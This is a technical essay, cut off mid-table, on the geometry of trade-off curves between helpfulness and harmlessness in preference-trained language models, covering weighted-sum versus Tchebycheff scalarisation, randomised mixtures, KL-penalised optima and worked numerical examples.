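# The measured shape of trade-off curves between helpfulness and harmlessness in trained language models

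## Why the shape of a trade-off curve matters to a weighted sum

Developers train large language models to be both helpful and harmless. A helpful response does what the user asked for, accurately and in full, and a harmless one doesn't give anyone the means to hurt themselves or others. For most requests, these goals don't conflict. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug, the most helpful answer is also harmless. The goals do conflict when a user asks how to open a neighbour's front door at night without a key. Step-by-step instructions would score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, while a flat refusal would do the opposite. A partial answer, such as a general account of how a pin lock works with the advice to call a locksmith, would fall between the two.

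A trade-off curve shows how much of one goal a developer must give up to gain more of the other. Developers often train the model to maximize a sum of the two scores with fixed weights. This method can miss worthwhile compromises if the curve dips inward, because no choice of weights will select a point in the dip.

### From comparisons to two scores

In preference training, people or another AI model compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the more helpful one. In a separate round, they mark the more harmless one. The developer trains a reward model on each set of comparisons. A reward model is a neural network that gives any response a numerical score, with higher scores for the kind of response the raters preferred.

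During reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward models score them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the language model in this role a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

Reward models make mistakes, and a policy that chases their scores without limit can drift into text that the scores overrate. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the reference model, the model from which preference training starts. This KL penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The training objective for a policy π is then

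w·H(π) + (1 − w)·S(π) − β·KL(π ‖ reference model)

where H is average helpfulness, S is average harmlessness, w is a weight between 0 and 1, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty has effects of its own on the curve. The classical result about dents concerns the first two terms, so the argument below sets β to zero.

### Fronts, chords and dents

Each policy has an average helpfulness score and an average harmlessness score, so it appears on a chart as a single point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical. The attainable set contains the points of all the policies that the developer allows. Its Pareto front consists of the points at which neither score can rise without the other falling. A front is convex if it never falls below a chord, the straight line between two of its points. A convex front is therefore straight or bulges outward, up and to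 the right. A front is non-convex if it has a dent, a stretch that falls below such a chord.

Authors use "convex" and "concave" in opposite senses. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) treats problems in which lower is better on both axes, so its convex curve bends towards the origin. If both axes are reversed so that higher is better, the same good shape bulges away from the origin, and a mathematician who reads it as the graph of a function will call it concave. *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé) uses "concave" for the bad shape, as a synonym for non-convex. With any source, it is safest to check which way the axes run and whether the curve lies above or below its chords.

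### Why no weight reaches a dent

For a fixed weight w, all points with the same weighted sum c lie on the straight line w·helpfulness + (1 − w)·harmlessness = c, which has slope −w/(1 − w). Raising c moves the line outward without changing its slope. The largest achievable weighted sum is the value of c at which the line last touches the attainable set, and training would select the policies at the point of contact. Changing w tilts the line and may move the point of contact, but the line stays straight. If the outer boundary of the attainable set has a dent, a line moving in from outside reaches at least one edge of the dent before the bottom, so no weight would make training select the policies at the bottom.

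To prove this, let P be a point in a dent, lying below the chord between two attainable points A and B, with a helpfulness score strictly between theirs. Let Q be the point on the chord directly above P. Q has the same helpfulness as P and more harmlessness, so its weighted sum is larger than P's for every w below 1. Q also lies some fraction t of the way from A to B, so its weighted sum is an average of theirs, in the proportions 1 − t and t. This average cannot exceed the larger of the two sums, so A or B has a weighted sum at least as large as Q's, and therefore larger than P's. At w = 1, only helpfulness counts, so whichever of A and B is more helpful has a larger sum than P. P therefore does not maximize the weighted sum at any weight. The proof does not assume that any policy achieves Q, which matters once policies may choose at random.

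A weighted sum can therefore select only points on the edge of the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around the attainable set. Roijers and colleagues (2013) note in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that researchers who study problems with several objectives use "convex hull" more narrowly than geometers do, to mean only the policies that are best for some choice of weights.

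On a convex front the converse also holds, and every point is a maximiser at some weight. This follows from the supporting hyperplane theorem, which *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses. A line can be drawn through any edge point of a convex region so that the whole region lies on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weight. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) works through two awkward cases. If the front is a straight line from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2), all its points tie at equal weights, and any other weights put the maximum at one end. If a weight is zero, a maximiser may not be on the front. For example, with all the weight on the first score, (0.8, 0.2) ties with (0.8, 0.7), even though (0.8, 0.7) has a better second score.

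Three policies are enough to form a dent. Let A = (1, 0) be a model that always complies, B = (0, 1) a model that always refuses, and C = (0.4, 0.4) a model that gives cautious partial answers. All three are on the Pareto front, since none scores at least as high as another on both measures. The chord from A to B passes through (0.4, 0.6), so C lies 0.2 below it.

| Weight w on helpfulness | A = (1, 0) | B = (0, 1) | C = (0.4, 0.4) | Selected |
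|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A or B (tie) |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | A |

For any weight w between 0 and 1, A scores w, B scores 1 − w, and C scores 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never has the highest score. Making the dent shallower doesn't change this as long as C stays inside the chord between A and B. At (0.49, 0.49), for example, C still falls short of the highest score at every weight. At (0.6, 0.6), which is outside the chord, C has the highest score for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

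### A rule that picks the compromise

A developer who wants C can instead rate each policy by the smaller of its two scores and choose the policy with the highest rating. A and B are each rated 0 and C is rated 0.4, so the developer chooses C.

This is the simplest case of the Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) rule. In the general form, the developer picks an ideal point, at or slightly beyond the best attainable value on each score. The developer then multiplies a policy's shortfall on each score by a weight, and chooses the policy whose larger product is smallest. With (1, 1) as the ideal point and weights of one half, the larger product is 0.5 for A and B and 0.3 for C.

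The rule can reach any point on any front, even inside a dent. If the ideal point is slightly beyond the best values, and the weights are inversely proportional to the two shortfalls of a point P on the front, then P's weighted shortfalls are equal. A policy with a smaller worst weighted shortfall would have to beat P on both scores, which is impossible because P is on the front. On the chart, policies that the rule scores equally form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and the corner can fit into a dent. A policy that is worse than P on one score and no better on the other can still tie with P and be chosen. Roijers and colleagues guard against this by adding a small penalty on the sum of the shortfalls.

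Weighted sums remain popular despite this because they are easy to train on. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, and weighting the totals gives the same result as weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up. The Tchebycheff rule lacks this property. Roijers and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next, with (3, 3) as the ideal point and equal weights. The rule returns 0, a perfect result, when applied to the total, but −3.03 when applied at each step and then added up. An algorithm that relies on adding rewards will therefore optimise the wrong quantity.

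### What a weighted sum assumes about preferences

Economists call two goods perfect substitutes when a person will exchange one for the other at the same rate, however much of each they already have. A weighted sum treats helpfulness and harmlessness this way. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, one unit of helpfulness is always worth w/(1 − w) units of harmlessness, so a fall in harmlessness from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers the sum by as much as a fall from 0.1 to zero.

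A weighted sum is right for some goods. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of goods that a person buys and sells on an open market, where prices supply the weights. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine whose owner can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. An owner who cares only about revenue should never choose the poorer site if its yield lies below the chord between the other two. An owner who wants to keep two sets of clients reasonably content may well choose it, and no pair of prices can represent that preference.

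The same division applies to language models. A developer who would trade the two scores at a fixed rate loses nothing by missing C, because C is worth 0.4 whatever the rate, and either A or B is worth at least 0.5. Missing C matters when the developer objects to very low values of either score. It seems likely that most developers do, since few would release A, which always complies, or B, which always refuses.

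Such a developer would see the trained models jump from one extreme to the other as the weights change. In the three-point example, if the developer runs a sweep (a series of models trained with different weights) and each run finds the exact maximum, every model with w below 0.5 is B and every model with w above 0.5 is A. Finer steps around 0.5 only produce more copies of A and B. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual way of setting weights as a half-blind loop in which engineers try some numbers, watch the behaviour and adjust. When the front has a dent, engineers can't learn from this loop that C exists.

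### The result from engineering design to language models

Engineers already widely knew this result in 1997, when Das and Dennis explained it geometrically. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) applied it to reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. They argued that a system should return a set of policies approximating the whole front, and they provided three test problems with known fronts so that researchers could see which parts of a front a method had missed.

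Deep Sea Treasure is a widely used test problem of this kind, in which a submarine searches a grid for ten treasures that grow more valuable with distance. The two goals are a short trip and a large treasure, and the front is dented along its whole length. Van Moffaert and colleagues ran a weighted-sum learner and a Chebyshev learner on it with weights across the full range. They measured the area of the chart that the discovered policies covered, counting from a trip of 25 moves and no treasure. The weighted sum covered 762 on average and the Chebyshev rule 938. In the standard version, the nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one move, and the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19. Those two alone cover exactly 762, so the weighted-sum learner evidently found only the two ends of the front. All ten treasures would cover 1,155. The Chebyshev learner also missed some, so training is not guaranteed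 to find a policy even when the rule can single it out.

Roijers and colleagues argued that whether dents in the curve matter depends on whether the user's preferences are linear and whether policies may choose at random. Hayes and colleagues turned that analysis into advice for practitioners. More recently, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) examines the limits of weighted sums on small discrete test problems, and *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) examines them in engineering design. Language-model researchers now use these limits as a reason to build new training methods. Lu and colleagues cite both the Roijers and Hayes surveys when they argue for weights that change during training.

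The theorem applies only if a front has a dent, in which case a weighted sum will miss the points inside it. Deep Sea Treasure has a dented front because of where the treasures lie on its map. No comparable map exists for a language model. Only an analysis of the allowed policies and measurements of trained models can show whether the front between helpfulness and harmlessness has dents.

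## Why choosing at random between policies fills dents

A developer who has model A, which always complies, and model B, which always refuses, can flip a coin to choose which one answers each request. Over many requests, this mixture averages 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness. That is better than model C, which gives cautious partial answers and scores 0.4 on both. C is on the Pareto front if the developer can only pick one of the three models, but it drops off once the developer can also choose between them at random, and the dent disappears.

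### Averages are linear in the policy

The same thing happens with any two policies. Let p(x) be the frequency of prompt x, π(y|x) the probability that policy π gives response y to it, and h(x, y) the helpfulness score of that response. Average helpfulness is then

H(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) h(x, y)

The policy's probabilities appear in this sum only as multipliers of fixed scores, so H is linear in the policy. A mixture M that uses B with probability t and A otherwise gives each response with probability (1 − t)·π_A(y|x) + t·π_B(y|x). Substituting this into the sum gives H(M) = (1 − t)·H(A) + t·H(B). The same equation holds for average harmlessness, with the same t, so M lies on the chord from A to B, a fraction t of the way along.

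The attainable set of all random policies therefore contains every chord between its points, which makes it convex. Its front can't have a dent, because some mixture on a chord is always better than a policy below it. Because the set is convex, every point on its front maximises some weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness.

A single language model can in principle reproduce the mixture without a separate coin flip. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the construction for any agent that acts step by step. At each step, the new policy averages the two old policies' probabilities for the next action, weighting each policy by how likely it was to have produced the history so far. Suppose the mixture chooses A or B with equal probability, and A opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. After "Sure", the combined model gives A's next-word probabilities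 a weight of 0.9 and B's a weight of 0.1. A model that kept weighting the two equally would often begin a response like A and finish it like B.

### The theorem for decision processes

Theorists have proved a sharper result for Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice. At each step, an agent chooses an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

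Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the attainable set is convex when policies may be random. Qiu and colleagues then showed that the set is a convex polytope, which is a polygon when there are two scores. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) add in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that every corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action they take in just one state.

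The proof represents each policy by how often, over the long run, it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible frequencies are exactly those that satisfy a finite list of linear equations and inequalities, so they form a polytope. Average scores are linear in these frequencies, so the possible scores form a polytope too. The argument requires both objectives to share the same transition probabilities, which helpfulness and harmlessness do because both reward models score the same text.

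Grand-Clément also proves that on a polytope every point of the front maximises a weighted sum of the two scores in which both weights are positive. If R is a point on the front, it is the only attainable point at least as good as R on both scores, so it maximises their plain sum under those two constraints. Linear programming duality allows the constraints to be replaced by extra weights on the scores, λ₁ and λ₂, each zero or more. R therefore maximises the weighted sum with weights 1 + λ₁ and 1 + λ₂ over all attainable points.

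### Adding a limit on KL divergence

These results set the KL penalty aside. Suppose instead that the developer allows only policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most K. If A and B both meet this limit, so does any mixture of them. The divergence is a sum of terms of the form π·log(π/π_ref), and each term is a convex function of π, meaning that its value at an average of two inputs is never above the average of its two values. Hence

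KL(M ‖ ref) ≤ (1 − t)·KL(A ‖ ref) + t·KL(B ‖ ref) ≤ K

The reduction in divergence can be large. If the reference model complies half the time and refuses half the time, A and B each have a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. Their even mixture is identical to the reference model and has a divergence of zero.

The policies within the limit therefore form a convex set, and the front still has no dent. The front is usually no longer a polygon, because the limit has a curved boundary. If the developer instead subtracts a KL penalty from each score, the penalty for a mixture of two policies is at most the average of their penalties. The mixture's penalised scores therefore lie on or above the chord between the two policies, and again no dent can form.

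### Panacea's theorem

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about language models. Their method trains one network that takes the weights on the scores as an input, so a user can change the balance without retraining. Each layer gets an adapter, a small trainable correction to its parameters, and the chosen score weights become part of the adapter. During training, the algorithm draws new score weights at random for each batch.

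According to their Theorem 4.1, this procedure recovers the entire Pareto front, with either a weighted sum or the Tchebycheff rule, under two assumptions:

- For every choice of weights, the network reaches the maximum of the training objective.
- The network can represent every probability distribution over responses.

Under the second assumption, the network can represent any mixture of policies, so the attainable set is convex and every point on the front maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. Under the first, training finds the policies that maximise these sums. Zhong and colleagues call both assumptions easy to satisfy.

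Zhong and colleagues claim in their proof that a mixture's score equals the average of its components' scores for all three training objectives they consider. This is true of average reward, but not when a KL penalty is added, because the penalty depends on the mixture's combined probabilities and not on each component separately. It is also not true of supervised fine-tuning, which maximises the average log probability of example responses. This step of the proof needs correcting, but the error is harmless here because the mixture scores at least as high as the average in both cases.

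The claim fails for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, because a mixture of two policies can score worse than the average of their scores. When β = 1 and the reference model assigns both responses equal probability, the objective is the logarithm of the preferred response's share of the pair's total probability. For example, one policy might give the preferred and rejected responses probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and another might give them 0.1 and 0.9. The shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and their logarithms average −1.20. An even mixture of the two policies gives the responses probabilities of 0.095 and 0.455, so the preferred response's share is 0.17 and its logarithm is −1.76, which is below the average.

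The developer can instead multiply the two policies' probabilities, each raised to a power equal to its weight in the blend, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This exactly averages the log-odds between the two responses. Because the DPO objective is a concave function of those log-odds, the blend scores at least the average of the two policies' scores on every objective. In the example, the blend's share is 0.5, with a logarithm of −0.69. The front therefore has no dent under DPO either, as long as the network can represent such blends.

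### Limited networks and imperfect training

No real network can represent every distribution over responses. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^2,300 different texts of 512 tokens. An adapter's rank measures how rich a correction it can make, and Zhong and colleagues fixed the rank of theirs at 8 plus one for each score. By their count, a standard rank-8 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has nearly 20 million parameters.

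A much weaker assumption is enough, however. For any two models on the front, the network only has to represent some model that does at least as well as their mixture on both scores. A mixture of complying and refusing seems easy to represent, because the first few words of a response usually determine whether the model complies or refuses, and the network only has to give both openings a reasonable probability. Mixtures of two models that differ throughout a response may be harder. Zhong and colleagues report that adapters of rank 4 performed about as well as training all the parameters. This is encouraging for small adapters, but it doesn't test whether they can represent mixtures.

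A developer can also get around the limit by keeping two trained models and having the serving software choose between them at random. This requires running two models, or storing two adapters for one model. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2009 proof that mixing the deterministic policies found with weighted sums is enough to build the whole front.

Training that stops short of the maximum is probably the more serious problem. If an algorithm could adjust response probabilities directly, a weighted sum would have no local maximum below the global one, because it would be a linear function on a convex set. But training adjusts network parameters, and the probabilities depend on them nonlinearly, so the algorithm can settle at a local optimum. It may also never sample the responses it should reinforce. If the reference model refuses a kind of request 9,999 times in 10,000, reinforcement learning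 rarely samples a compliant answer to reward.

A training run can improve the weighted sum while making one of the scores worse. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) analyses this using covariances, which measure how two scores vary together across the model's current responses. In a small training step, a score rises if its covariance with the weighted sum is positive and falls if it is negative. Suppose the weights are equal, helpfulness has a variance of 1, and its covariance with harmlessness is −2. Its covariance with the weighted sum is then ½·1 + ½·(−2) = −0.5, so helpfulness falls. The covariances change as the model changes, so a score can rise early in training and fall later, even when the objectives don't conflict on the front. Models from unfinished runs can therefore form a dented curve although the attainable front has no dent.

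### One fixed response per prompt

Developers sometimes run a model so that it always chooses the most probable next token. The model is then deterministic, meaning that it gives the same response whenever it receives the same prompt, and the mixture argument no longer applies. Qiu and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can miss points on the front of a class of deterministic policies. With a single prompt and the responses A, B and C, none of the dent is filled.

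Choosing at random matters less when scores are averages over many prompts, because a model can comply with some requests and refuse others. Suppose four requests are equally common. Each refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. Compliance raises helpfulness by 1 but lowers harmlessness by a different amount for each request. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, compliance gives the higher weighted sum when w times the gain in helpfulness exceeds (1 − w) times the loss in harmlessness, so each request has its own threshold for w.

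| Request | Harmlessness lost by complying | Model complies when w exceeds | Average scores after this switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a pin lock work? | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.25, 0.94) |
| Which lockpicks suit a beginner? | 0.5 | 0.33 | (0.50, 0.81) |
| How do I open my neighbour's door? | 1 | 0.50 | (0.75, 0.56) |
| How do I do it without waking them? | 2 | 0.67 | (1.00, 0.06) |

The curve starts at (0, 1), where the model refuses everything, and bulges outward. Each request offers only two extremes, complying or refusing. But as the weight on helpfulness rises, the policy that maximizes the weighted sum complies first with the requests that lose the least harmlessness per unit of helpfulness, so it moves through the compromises one request at a time.

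Mathematicians call this way of combining sets a Minkowski average. The result is the set of all averages you can get by taking one point from each prompt's set of possible scores. By the Shapley–Folkman theorem, it becomes nearly convex as the number of sets grows. With two scores, you can reach any point in the convex hull of the average by choosing at random on at most two prompts and using fixed responses on the rest. A point on the front requires a random choice on at most one prompt.

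Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a matching result for decision processes. Any point on an edge between two neighbouring corners needs randomness in only one state. If each prompt counts as a state and each complete response as an action, this becomes the statement about prompts. With N equally common prompts and scores between 0 and 1, making the model deterministic by replacing the one random choice with a fixed response changes each average score by at most 1/N, or 0.001 for 1,000 prompts.

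All this assumes that the network can treat prompts differently. If it has only a general level of caution, all four requests in the table switch together, and the average has the same shape as the curve for a single prompt. Real networks are somewhere in between, since training a model to comply with one request also makes it more willing to comply with similar ones. The bound therefore depends on how many groups of prompts the network can handle separately. With ten equally common groups, it is 0.1, which is large enough that a dent could be visible.

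### Ties on straight stretches

Mixing A and B replaces the dent with a straight line, but maximizing a weighted sum still can't pick out a particular mixture on that line. At equal weights, all mixtures of A and B tie, and at any other weights, A or B alone scores highest.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this. The best achievable weighted sum is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights. The same scores remain best along each straight piece, and the best policy jumps where two pieces meet. For A and B, the function is the larger of w and 1 − w, which has a kink at w = 0.5.

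This also exposes a gap in Panacea's theorem. Zhong and colleagues argue that if training missed a sizeable part of the front, the network would be suboptimal for a sizeable range of weights. But on a straight stretch, the points between the ends A and B are optimal at only one weight. If that weight is 0.5, a network could return A above it and B below it, be optimal at every weight, and never produce a compromise.

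All points on an exactly straight stretch of the front share one weight, so changing the weight can't separate them. The method in *SURF* (2026), which steers the weight to cover the front evenly, therefore doesn't help there. Qiu and colleagues point out that the Tchebycheff rule can give each of these points its own weights. A developer can also mix the models at the two ends of the stretch in chosen proportions, or set a minimum for one score and maximise the other.

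The KL penalty removes the tie without any of these steps. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the general language-model objective as weighted average rewards minus a charge for deviating from the reference model. When the charge is KL divergence, it is strictly convex, so a mixture of two different policies always pays less than the average of their charges. Two policies therefore can't tie for the maximum, because their mixture would beat both. The single best policy has a known formula, which Zhong and colleagues also give:

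π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( [w·h(x, y) + (1 − w)·s(x, y)] / β )

Here s(x, y) is the response's harmlessness score. The best policy changes smoothly with w, at a speed that depends on β. If the reference model complies half the time and full compliance and refusal are the only responses, the formula gives these probabilities of complying:

| Weight w on helpfulness | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
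| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | any value (tie) |
| 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1 |

With a small β there is no longer an exact tie, but most of the change still happens within a narrow band of weights. At β = 0.02, a sweep in steps of 0.1 would show two clusters and one model between them. Only the ratio of the scores to β matters in the formula, so multiplying the scores by five narrows the band as much as dividing β by five. Zhong and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.02 and applied this fivefold scaling to the outputs of the reward models they had trained.

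### A good average without a good response

The coin flip between A and B has better averages than C, but few people would want to use it. Someone who asks how to open a neighbour's door gets either a refusal or full instructions for a break-in, while C gives a cautious partial answer every time. The mixture fills the dent in the averages without ever producing a response like C's.

Hayes and colleagues describe two ways of valuing a policy that separate these cases. One averages the scores and then calculates the usefulness of those averages. The other calculates the usefulness of each outcome and then averages the results. The two always agree if usefulness is a weighted sum of the scores, but they can disagree otherwise, for example if a response is only as good as the smaller of its two scores.

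| Policy | Average scores | Smaller of the two averages | Average of each response's smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The right calculation depends on who bears the consequences. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose flexible employer lets early days make up for late ones. The utility of the averages suits this commuter, but not one whose employer fines each late arrival. A programmer who sends an assistant hundreds of requests a day resembles the first commuter, since an occasional refusal takes up a few seconds. A person who asks once whether two medicines are safe together is more like the patient in another of their examples, who has one chance to choose a treatment and gains nothing from other patients' good outcomes.

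Developers have reasons to care about both averages and individual outcomes. A developer can reasonably trade off overall refusal rates and user satisfaction as averages, but averages can hide rare, severe harm. For a reservoir, Hayes and colleagues reject any random policy that might open the dam gates and flood a town, however good its other outcomes. A model that usually refuses to explain how to make a weapon but sometimes complies has a similar flaw, especially as a user can ask again. An average could account for such harm if the harmlessness score fell in proportion to the damage, but a reward model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer doesn't guarantee this.

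Mixtures can't fill the dent between A, B and C for anyone who values each response separately. Averaging over prompts doesn't fill it either. A model that complies with mild requests and refuses dangerous ones is much more sensible than one that flips a coin, but a weighted sum still never selects the partial answer for a prompt where that answer lies below the chord.

The remedy is to apply the non-linear rule to each response before averaging. The developer can take the smaller of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, or a Tchebycheff rating, and train on the result as an ordinary reward. Such rules don't add up over the steps of an episode, but this matters less for single responses, since a reward model can score the finished text.

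Zhong and colleagues write their Tchebycheff objective for reinforcement learning in this form, although their theorem concerns the version that uses averages. The two versions rank C and the coin flip differently. With (1, 1) as the ideal point and weights of one half, the larger weighted shortfall of C is 0.3. The coin flip has a shortfall of 0.25 when the rule uses its average scores, so it beats C, but 0.5 when the rule rates each response, so it loses to C.

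A developer who doesn't want to commit to one rule could compare whole distributions of scores. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto optimality to distributions, with self-driving cars as one motivation. Under such a definition, a policy that is moderately good every time does not necessarily rank below one that alternates between extremes, even if the second has better average scores.

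## How the KL penalty shapes a curve of trained models

If policies can randomize, the front between average helpfulness and average harmlessness has no inward dent, with or without a limit on KL divergence. A plotted curve of trained models can still have one, even if every training run reaches its exact optimum, because the models in a sweep usually share one penalty weight β, and the same β can leave some of them much closer to the reference model than others.

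### The exact optimum of penalised training

For a prompt x, write r_w(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + (1 − w)·s(x, y) for the weighted reward of response y. In this notation, the earlier formula for the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_w(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that this policy is the best, take logarithms and rearrange to get r_w = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the training objective, for any policy π, into

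β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser.

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The reference model supplies the starting probabilities, and the exponential multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 0.1, scoring 0.3 higher than another response multiplies a response's probability relative to the other's by e³, or about 20. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the same formula and compares β to the scale parameter of a logit model, which economists use to describe how sharply people favour the better of several options. Gans also proves that if the model has finitely many possible responses and one has the highest weighted reward, nearly all the probability moves to that response as β shrinks.

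*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that tilting only reweights responses the reference model already supports. So a compromise that the reference model never gives will be missing from the curve at every weight.

At a fixed β, the two end models of a sweep determine every optimal model between them. Let π_h be the optimal model when only helpfulness counts and π_s the optimal model when only harmlessness counts. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the optimum for any weights in between as their weighted geometric mean, π_h^w · π_s^(1−w), rescaled to add up to 1. A coin flip between the two end models takes the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, so it lands on the chord. The geometric mean favours responses that have some probability in both models over responses that are common in one and almost absent from the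 other. The path of the sweep depends on the form of the penalty. With the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions in the formula, the same paper derives an optimum based on a harmonic mean.

### What a sweep at one β traces

The two weights add up to 1, so the training objective equals

w·(H − β·KL) + (1 − w)·(S − β·KL)

The sweep therefore traces the front of the penalised scores, H − β·KL and S − β·KL, and that front never curves inward. Zhong and colleagues also include the penalty in each score, so for reinforcement learning their theorem doesn't determine the shape of the curve when H and S are plotted without the penalty.

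Each trained model is still optimal among the policies that are no further from the reference model. If any of them had a higher weighted sum at the model's weight, it would also have a higher training objective. Each point therefore lies on the front for some KL limit, but the limit changes along the sweep, so a line through the points joins pieces of different fronts.

Including the KL penalty in the scores can make little difference to the curve. *SURF* scores one sweep with and without the penalty, for a small model trained with β = 0.05 to write summaries that are good and faithful to the source. With evenly spaced weights, the curve covers an area of 3.76 with the penalty and 4.00 without it, and a measure of how unevenly the models are spaced is 0.65 in both cases. The penalty probably lowered the scores of all the models in that sweep by a small and similar amount.

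*SURF* also gives the speed at which the optimum moves along the penalised front as w changes, when the model makes a single choice among complete responses:

speed = √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(h − s) / β

The variance is calculated over the current model's own responses. Models are farther apart on the curve where the balance between the helpfulness and harmlessness scores varies more from one of a model's responses to another.

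### A Gaussian illustration

The next two examples use invented numbers to show how far a curve at fixed β can lie from the front.

Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of the reference model's responses follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and let v = (w, 1 − w) be the pair of weights. Tilting this distribution shifts the average scores by Σv/β and leaves the covariance unchanged. The KL divergence is vᵀΣv/(2β²). Because the shift is linear in w, varying w at fixed β traces an exactly straight line.

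Let each score have a variance of 1, and let the correlation between them be −0.5. The table lists shifts from the reference model's averages as (helpfulness, harmlessness) pairs.

| Weight w on helpfulness | Shift at β = 1 | KL at β = 1 | β that gives a KL of 0.5 | Shift at a KL of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, −0.5) |
| 0.75 | (0.625, −0.125) | 0.22 | 0.66 | (0.94, −0.19) |
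| 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.125 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.25 | (−0.125, 0.625) | 0.22 | 0.66 | (−0.19, 0.94) |
| 0 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | (−0.5, 1) |

At β = 1, the middle model has only a quarter of the KL divergence of the models at either end of the curve. Responses that score higher on one reward tend to score lower on the other, so the weighted sum varies less between responses and training can raise it less. Halving β for the middle model alone brings it to the same KL as the end models and doubles its gains to (0.5, 0.5). At equal KL, the points lie on an ellipse, so the front bulges outward, but a sweep at fixed β shows it as a straight line.

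The effect is larger when the scores conflict more. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports a rank correlation of about −0.65 between helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on two widely used datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. The responses came from a model not yet trained for either score. If the scores were normally distributed and the same correlation held among responses to a single prompt, the middle model would have a KL of 0.09, compared with 0.5 for the models at the ends of the curve. Raising its KL to 0.5 would increase its gain on each score from 0.18 to 0.42.

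Rewards with different spreads can distort the curve further. Suppose helpfulness has a variance of 4, harmlessness has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1.5. At β = 1, a model trained only for helpfulness gains 4 in helpfulness and 1.5 in harmlessness, while one trained only for harmlessness gains 1.5 and 1. The first model is better on both scores, so the chart shows no trade-off, but its KL is 2 and the other's is 0.5. Raising the helpfulness model's β to 2 lowers its KL to 0.5 and its gains to 2 and 0.75, and the trade-off reappears.

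In the Gaussian case, the gain in weighted reward is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so the first steps away from the reference model bring the largest gains per unit of KL. Researchers have also observed this square-root pattern in real training runs.

### A dent on a convex attainable set

For the second illustration, suppose the reference model has three possible responses to a prompt:

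| Response | Scores (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Probability in the reference model |
|---|---|---|
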